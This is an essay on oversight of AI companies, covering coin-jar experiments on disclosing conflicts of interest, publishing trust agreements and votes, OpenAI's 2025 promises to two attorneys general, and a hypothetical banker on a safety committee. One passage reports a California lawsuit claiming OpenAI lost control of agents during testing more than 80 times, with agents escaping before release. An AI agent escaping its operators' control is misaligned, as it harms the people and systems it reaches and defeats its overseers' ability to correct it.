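Declaring an interest is the easiest remedy. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it. But an experiment with jars of coins suggests that disclosure can make advice worse.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to guess how much money was in several jars, and paid them more for closer guesses. The guessers saw the jars briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, each sent a guesser a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and only some of their guessers were told about this conflict of interest.

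| Adviser's position | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict were more sceptical, going $6.02 below the suggestion on average, compared with $3.35 when they didn't know. But disclosure also led advisers to raise their suggestions by $4, so the guesses still ended up $1.33 higher. The average guess in the last row is close to the jars' average value of about $18 only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to underestimate a jar of coins. On individual jars, these guesses were further off, and the guessers earned the least.

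Cain and colleagues tested their two explanations for the exaggeration in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). An adviser who expects people to discount the advice may exaggerate more to compensate, and one who has warned them of the bias may feel entitled to push harder. They also found a partial remedy. People were better at discounting biased advice when they saw it alongside unbiased advice, which is a good reason to give overseers their own analysts.

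Later experiments differ on how common the harm is. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used jars of coins, but gave their advisers reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make things worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, looked at why some studies find that disclosure helps. They argue that it works best in laboratory settings where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

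Disclosure could work better or worse in a boardroom than in these experiments. Directors meet for years and can punish a colleague who misleads them, so a member who has declared an interest has good reason not to exaggerate. But a banker may sincerely believe that a delay would be a mistake, and colleagues will find that bias harder to discount than deliberate exaggeration. Rejecting someone's advice can also feel rude just after they have been honest about a conflict. Disclosure is most useful when it leads to a further step, such as a sale of shares or a recusal.

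### Publishing the rules and the votes

Publishing the documents that define a body's powers is a different kind of openness, and the coin experiments don't count against it. It affects how overseers are selected and removed, because outsiders can see who could overrule them. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, publishes its whole trust agreement, including the rules for appointing and removing trustees and the actions that need the trust founder's consent.

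Anthropic kept its trust agreement private for three years, until it filed to sell shares. Before then, the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that an auditor could read the agreement and publish an opinion of it. OpenAI could still use that compromise for the September 2024 board resolution that sets out its safety committee's authority and the contract that gives the committee a right of approval. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, was still asking for both texts in September.

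Votes require more care to publish. They would show whether a critic such as Paul Christiano had been outvoted and whether a member always sided with a former employer. But they could also reveal to a hostile state which safeguards the committee doubted, and members might speak less freely. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee names its dissenters at once but withholds its transcripts for about five years. A safety committee could similarly wait six months after each release, then publish the vote count and any conditions it imposed, with the security details removed.

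### Advice without a vote

An advisory council can give a company a constituency's knowledge without giving that constituency power over decisions. If a company wants to know how a defence ministry will react to a new AI model, it can ask a retired general who has no say in whether to release it. Adams and Ferreira's model of boards supports this arrangement, since executives may be franker with people who can't block their decisions.

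To learn what executives tell the council, the overseers should have the right to call council members directly and to see what the company has asked them. A council seat also gives its holder less standing in a crisis than a board seat. An adviser can phone worried investors after a board dismisses its chief executive, but won't have as much influence with them as a director who voted for the dismissal.

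### What two states required of OpenAI

A company can repeal its own rules unless it has promised someone outside the company that it won't. OpenAI made such promises in October 2025 to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. It had first proposed ending its nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

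Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission. The table lists the concessions that matter most for oversight.

| Promise | What is known about compliance |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' returns | No public evidence either way |
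| The safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds | The committee has formally asked for two delays |
| The committee's chair attends the company's board meetings and gets the same information as its directors | Little is public |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Met in September 2026 |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public sign of staff for oversight by September 2026 |
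| Most of the company's directors are independent | The company's board judges this itself |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | First report due around the end of October 2026; publication unconfirmed |

The two delays became public at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, where Zico Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI had not announced any of this, so the committee had looked more passive than it was. The testimony also weakens a complaint by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two delays are some evidence that it has, though nobody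 outside OpenAI knows how long they lasted or what they achieved.

Christiano's appointment gave the Foundation a second director who isn't on the company's board about six weeks before the deadline. Delaware's wording clearly allows that director to be a newcomer. California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean that someone already on both boards had to give up the company seat. The looser reading, which allows a newcomer, leaves nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards. Those nine must take yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's compliance chief helps provide it.

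The attorneys general have powers that no trustee has. California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the plan. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. But the right to notice doesn't include the power to block a change, and a state office has many other companies to watch.

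On 16 November 2026 California sued the Foundation and the company over the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has found, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports.

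The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so it will not directly test the 2025 promises. The fines are small. At $2,500 per violation for each defendant, a thousand violations would cost the two defendants a total of $5 million. Court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to surrender profits, would matter much more. The case also exposes a gap in the committee's work. The agents escaped during testing, long before any release, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The committee has authority over development as well as release, but it can't act on incidents it hasn't heard about.

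### A bank chief is offered a seat

Suppose an AI company invites the current chief executive of a large bank to join its five-member safety committee. The bank uses the company's models to answer customers' questions and hopes to earn fees when the company sells shares. The banker also owns shares in a data-centre builder.

A ban on current stakes would block the appointment as it stands. The banker can sell the data centre shares within a week, but a bank chief's pay depends on the bank's profits, and the bank gains if the AI company grows quickly. Recusal would not be enough, because nearly every big release affects the fees the bank hopes to earn. The company could instead offer the banker a place on its advisory council now, and a committee seat once they have retired and sold their shares in the bank.

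Suppose the banker accepts, retires two years later and joins the committee for a single five-year term. The cooling-off rule bars the banker from taking a job with the AI company soon after the term ends, but not from joining an investment firm that owns part of it. The company could extend the ban to its large investors and suppliers, though few financiers would then want the seat. Two of the other four members are safety specialists, and the committee has its own analysts.

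In the first year, executives tell the committee that delaying a new model by two months would put the company in breach of a loan. The banker reads the contract and finds that the lender's only remedy would be to charge more interest. The committee orders the delay, and the banker explains it to large shareholders, who might not have listened to an academic. In this case the appointment has extended the committee's reach.

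A year later, another model passes every security test that matters to a bank, but the analysts find weak signs that it could help someone make a pathogen. The two specialists want three more months of tests. The banker has spent a career weighing risks with a record of past losses, which this one lacks. No rule requires the banker to recuse, since the banker has no financial stake and no prospect of a job. The banker votes for release in good faith, and the specialists lose three to two.

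The public will learn how the vote split when the count is published six months later, with the model already in use. A third specialist might have changed the result, but the committee would have had one fewer person who could read a loan contract or calm investors. The existing members also chose which banker to invite, and they are unlikely to have picked one who had publicly called for slower releases.
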